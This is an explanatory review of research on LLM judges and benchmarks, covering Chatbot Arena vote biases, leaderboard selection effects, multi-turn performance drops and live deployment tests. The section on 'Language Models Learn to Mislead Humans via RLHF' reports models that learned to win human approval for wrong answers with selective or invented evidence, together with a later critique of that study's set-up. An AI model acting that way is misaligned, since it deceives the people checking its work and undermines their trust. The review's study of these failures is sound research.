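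Defenders of LLM judges can reply that the judges are meant to predict human preference, which tests of knowledge or safety don't measure. For example, a person who asks for help with a difficult email cares about tone and clarity, which a multiple-choice test can't assess. Among Feuer and colleagues' eight models, the human votes correlated only 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM. A judge that reproduced the votes perfectly would therefore have matched the graded tests only a little better than Arena-Hard did.

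The reply works for a paper that claims only that people will prefer its model, but not for one that claims better reasoning or more accurate answers. Feuer and colleagues point to several papers whose abstracts claim such improvements but whose evidence comes mainly from judges. Their own substitute is also open to dispute, because they measure honesty with knowledge tests, and a model that can produce the right answer may still give a misleading one.

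### Weaknesses of the votes

Researchers who validate LLM judges often treat Chatbot Arena votes as ground truth, as Verga and colleagues did when they tested panels of judges. Dubois and colleagues more cautiously call the votes a "silver standard", and Liu and colleagues say they use them for lack of a better alternative.

Voters respond to style as well as content. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which favours longer answers. It matched 59.8% of votes on the harder prompts, a higher share than three of the nine reward models they used for training. On questions with checkable answers, it picked the right answer only 46% of the time, slightly below chance. Some voters may have had good reasons to want more detail, but favouring length evidently helps predict votes without helping to identify correct answers.

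Chatbot Arena now also publishes a ranking that adjusts for style. Li and colleagues use the same approach for Arena-Hard, adding terms for answer length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry model. They tested it by changing the instructions to Llama 3.1 70B:

| Instruction | Arena-Hard score | After style adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
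| Use more markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Use no markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

The adjustment removed the nine-point advantage from asking for detail. It also put the version with more markdown almost seven points below the normal one, although their raw scores were nearly equal. Either the instruction made the content worse or the adjustment went too far. A style-adjusted ranking of human votes relies on the same kind of regression, so it also estimates what people would choose if style were equal.

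The site's voters also lean towards software developers, according to Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix of prompts changes over time as well. English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025, so a benchmark with a fixed set of English prompts has become less representative of what users ask.

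Singh and colleagues' main criticism is that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Their data covered two million votes and 243 models. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The team discloses that most of its members work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result on the leaderboard, as it does in a search over training settings. In one experiment, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. That difference is within the margin of error, so chance alone could explain it. A single score on the site had a standard error of about ten points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average. Those 20 points correspond to a win rate of 53% instead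 of 50%, a difference as large as some of the gains in tuning papers. The leaderboard version may also differ from the public one, in which case a benchmark and the voters are scoring different models.

Some companies also received far more of the site's prompts than others, and the prompts are useful for training. Google and OpenAI models took part in enough votes to receive an estimated 19% and 20% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. To see what such data is worth, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on three mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. GPT-4o then compared its answers to Arena-Hard's prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

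| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena-Hard win rate more than doubled while MMLU scores stayed flat or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to Chatbot Arena. The Arena data may also have made the model better at ordinary conversation, which MMLU does not measure, and no people voted on these models. Still, the experiment exposes a weakness in validating Arena-Hard against Chatbot Arena, the source of its prompts. If training on Arena data raises a model's rank with both the judge and the voters, the two rankings can keep agreeing while both become less accurate predictors of how the model performs elsewhere.

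## Evidence from longer conversations and real users

Of the three main benchmarks, only MT-Bench has a second turn, and Zheng and colleagues wrote it before any model had answered the first. A model that writes a dull travel post about Hawaii gets the same follow-up as one that writes a lively post. No user complains, corrects a misunderstanding or adds a detail that the first request left out. A higher score on these benchmarks is therefore direct evidence about how a model handles one or two complete requests, but only indirect evidence about longer conversations.

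### What a scripted follow-up leaves out

MT-Bench's second turn tests whether a model can keep track of its first answer and revise it. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, call such exchanges "episodic" because each turn sets a task that can be graded separately. They argue that real users often start with an incomplete request and fill in the details later.

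To test this, they split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One is a maths problem about how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and gives the numbers in later messages, choosing the next piece to suit the model's replies.

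Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when the instructions were split across several messages than when they were given in full at the start. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 93.8% to 67.9% on the maths problems. The models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces arrived in one message as a bulleted list, so the rewording explains little of the drop. An LLM judge scored only one of the six tasks, so a judge's preferences can't explain the drop either.

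Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times and attribute most of the drop to unreliability, with only a small loss of ability. They measure ability by the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On a pass-or-fail task, however, a model that goes from ten successes in ten runs to six keeps a 90th percentile of 100, so its measured ability does not change. The models could often still solve the problem, but a user who has the conversation only once may not get a successful run.

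One cause Laban and Hayashi identify is that models tended to give long, complete answers before they had enough information, then relied on their early guesses. Judges of single answers often reward long, complete answers, as Dubois and colleagues found with GPT-4 Turbo. Tuning that teaches a model to answer fully at once could therefore raise its benchmark score while making it worse at handling incomplete requests. Laban and Hayashi did not test this, because they had no versions of the same model from before and after preference tuning.

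The simulated user is also simpler than a real one, since it always supplies everything the model needs and rarely behaves unexpectedly. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations would go worse. But real users can notice a wrong assumption and correct it, which this simulated user wasn't instructed to do.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) also found that models do worse when instructions are split across turns. They lost at least 31% of their performance, and extra training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar drop in systems that look up documents when a question arrives in pieces, although at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

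*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cause is a breakdown in communication between user and model rather than a lack of capability. Adding a component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions reduced the loss. An earlier result from Laban and Hayashi complicates that explanation. When they restated every detail in a final message, GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still far below the 90.9% it reached when it got the same details in a list at the start. The model had all the information by the final message, so its earlier replies must have been hurting its performance.

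### Longer histories and stricter questions

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande et al., 2025) tests how well models use a long conversation history. Each of its 273 conversations has up to ten turns, and the model writes only the last reply. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. A good reply leaves out nuts without a reminder.

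The best of six leading models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4% of these tests, although such models had nearly perfect scores on MT-Bench at the time. The pass rate is low partly because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations in which at least three of the six models failed. The result is good evidence that MT-Bench misses some conversational skills, but it doesn't mean that models failed most ordinary conversations.

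The judges' results are more worrying for MT-Bench. When GPT-4o and Claude were given the whole conversation and general criteria for passing, they agreed with human raters only 37% of the time. The raters failed about 77% of the replies, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have agreed with them about twice as often. The judges must therefore have passed at least half of the replies that the raters failed.

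Agreement rose to 94% when the judge instead answered a yes-or-no question that a person had written for that conversation, such as whether any of the recipes contained nuts. MT-Bench's judge gets no such question, so it may miss that a model has forgotten a detail in the second turn, although models have less to remember in MT-Bench's short conversations.

A newer test, *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), draws its six types of failure from real conversations with a deployed system, which show what goes wrong in use better than intuition alone.

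### Preference-tuned models in longer conversations

Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, compared models before and after preference tuning. They added related questions and answers before AlpacaEval instructions to make conversations of up to eight user turns. The last request is the original instruction, so it makes sense with or without the earlier turns.

GPT-4.1 judged the final answers in two ways. One compares the model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the same instruction alone. The other compares it with the model's own answer to the instruction alone, so a score below 50% means that the model does worse late in a conversation. These are the results for Olmo 3 7B, an open model:

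| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | In conversation, against GPT-4 Turbo | In conversation, against its own single-turn answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.9% | 10.0% | 30.1% |
| DPO without multi-turn data | 42.8% | 37.4% | 35.0% |
| DPO with 10,000 added conversations | 43.8% | 39.1% | 41.2% |
| DPO with 20,000 added conversations | 44.7% | 43.4% | 44.2% |

The gain from ordinary DPO was larger in longer conversations than on AlpacaEval 2, which is the best evidence here that a single-turn gain can be useful beyond a single turn. But the tuned model's answers late in a conversation still lost to its own single-turn answers about two-thirds of the time.

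Adding 20,000 synthetic conversations to the training data raised the last score by 9.2 points. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 1.9 points, which is within sampling error, so a researcher who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have missed most of the improvement.

GPT-4.1 also wrote many of the preferred answers in the added training data, so it may favour the models that learned from them. This possible bias matters less in the last column, where the same model wrote both answers. But answer length could affect that column's scores, which are not adjusted for it, because a model may write less about a topic it has already discussed.

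The conversations are still scripted. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the earlier replies, and the user never reacts to the tested model. Because the final request is always complete, the experiment can't show whether DPO makes a model too quick to answer an incomplete one. Testing that would require running the same model, before and after tuning, on the split instructions that Laban and Hayashi used.

### Users judging work they asked for

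A user who asks for a report knows things that a judge doesn't, such as what would help with a current project. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) studies this with an assistant that writes research reports. The assistant infers a profile of the user from papers they choose, proposes ways to tailor the report, and then writes it. In tests with synthetic users and an LLM judge, it ranked first or second among several systems on four of five measures of report quality.

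Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 real users for 90 minutes each, using the users' own papers and questions. The users were satisfied with 73% of what the system produced. Their complaints about the rest included nine common problems that the automated measures had missed, such as profiles that overstated a user's expertise and reports that were too vague.

Balepur and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could find these problems when told what to look for. For each problem, they matched every output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked. They gave four judges the same context the user had, a definition of the problem, and six examples. No judge did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which would be right two-thirds of the time.

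This test was deliberately difficult, because one of the two liked outputs closely resembled the disliked one in style. The statistical correction for many comparisons also makes a small advantage hard to detect. The judges may have had some ability to predict satisfaction, but too little to replace asking the users.

The interviews had no control group that used a generic assistant, so the 73% doesn't show that tailoring the reports helped. In an earlier pilot, all five participants preferred tailored reports to generic ones, which is encouraging, but the sample was very small. The system used prompts rather than preference tuning, so the study provides evidence about the judges but not about any tuning method.

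*DSArena* provides a larger comparison, in which users submit their own data and questions, read two complete analyses by unnamed models, and choose the better one. On 500 such pairs, three LLM judges agreed with the users between 66.2% and 67.2% of the time. Users had to pick a winner, so random guessing would match their choices 50% of the time.

The judges' rankings of the 12 models also differed from the users' ranking, with Spearman correlations of 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In Frick and colleagues' data, GPT-4o matched single votes about as often but ranked chat models almost exactly as people did. Part of the difference may be chance, since each model in the DSArena sample appears in only about 83 pairs. But the judges' disagreements with users also followed a pattern, and errors of that kind don't average out:

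| Analysis with the advantage | Chosen by users | Chosen by judges, average |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| More tool calls (steps such as running code) | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |

These judges would probably understate how much users liked the change if tuning taught an agent to draw more charts, and overstate it if tuning taught the agent to run more checks. In Soumik's experiment with text answers, most judges favored formatting more than people did, so a judge's bias about presentation on one task may not hold on another.

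The users weren't necessarily right. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time, while the judges chose it between 68% and 78% of the time. This is weak evidence in the judges' favour, because they had also decided which report was more correct. With 37 pairs, the users' true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 57%. An independent statistician would have to check the reports to establish whether the users or the judges made more mistakes.

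### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human approval with known answers. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to check an answer, with the story available, or ten minutes to check a program.

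Training raised the share of outputs that people accepted as correct by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the story questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs. The share that were actually correct hardly changed. With one of the story reward models, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

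*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later found serious faults in the training. The code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, more than 85% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check it against the text.

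Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two story reward models, using the full stories and a newer Llama model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while correctness fell. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it didn't fall as it had in the original set-up. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the improvement in accuracy, but the original decline also depended on other details of the set-up.

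They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues' human results therefore still show that people approved more wrong answers from those models, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary preference tuning has that effect. One of the original authors defended the missing story as a realistic limit on what human raters see, but the paper didn't mention that the story was missing.

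Wen and colleagues' training signal, like the one in Zhou's experiment with maths answers, did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A judge on AlpacaEval 2 has a similar limitation when it can't verify a factual claim, so its preference for the tuned model's answer is weak evidence that the claim is true.

### Tests in live use

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Netflix that measured users' behavior rather than their preferences. A language model wrote short explanations of why a member might like a title, such as its resemblance to something they had watched. LLM judges checked each explanation using criteria adjusted to match human ratings and reasons. The model could revise a failed explanation up to three times before the system dropped it.

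For five weeks, some of a group of tens of millions of Netflix members saw explanations that had passed, while a control group saw none. The explanations increased viewing of titles new to the member by 0.2% and sessions in which the member found something to play by 0.3%. Both increases were statistically significant, and Netflix says they were large enough to matter at its scale.

Because the control group saw no explanations, the experiment shows that approved explanations were better than none, but not that the judges improved them. Separating the effect of the judges from that of the feature would have required a third group that saw explanations that had skipped the checks. Kong and colleagues say that agreement between judges and people is necessary but not sufficient for a benefit to users. Their weekly human reviews also found explanations that were confusing even though they had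 passed every required check.

An experiment in a university probability course is closer to the tuning papers. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (2025), Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write feedback on students' work. While grading, teaching assistants could pick one of two suggestions, edit one, or write their own feedback. The researchers turned these choices into preference pairs and trained the model on them before the next assignment.

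Ten current and former members of the course staff then compared feedback without knowing which model had written it. They preferred the DPO model's feedback in 56.8% of comparisons and GPT-4o's in 40.2%, and found neither suitable in the rest. They also rated the DPO model's feedback more insightful, at 3.13 out of 5 compared with 2.79 for GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o had no training on the course, so a better control for measuring the effect of DPO is a model that had supervised fine-tuning on past feedback from the course but no preference pairs. That model scored 2.82 for insight, so knowledge of the course alone doesn't seem to explain the DPO model's advantage. However, the DPO model had also learned from newer assignments, so some of the gain could come from the extra data. The staff never compared the two models directly.

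GPT-4o, acting as the judge, agreed with the staff that the DPO model gave better feedback than GPT-4o did. It gave the DPO model's feedback an overall score of 0.72 and its own 0.66, so favouring its own writing can't explain the result. It also scored the DPO model's feedback above the teachers', which got 0.68. Yet in live grading, the teaching assistants wrote their own feedback for between 49% and 71% of responses in the four assignments with usable data. They may have done so from habit or to stay in control, but the judge's score didn't predict how often they would use the model.

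When the assistants did take a suggestion, they chose the DPO model's more often than GPT-4o's in all three assignments that included both models and had no technical faults. The margin ranged from 1.5 to 13.7 percentage points. These figures are less reliable than the blinded comparison because only one assistant graded each problem and the problems changed every time.

Woodrow and colleagues tested a tuned model with an LLM judge, then with blinded experts, and then in daily use. Very few studies do all three. Balepur and colleagues found that even in research on personalisation, where the user's view matters most, only two of 31 papers at a major 2025 conference had tested their systems with real end users. However, Woodrow and colleagues did not measure whether the students learned more, which is the outcome that matters most in a course.
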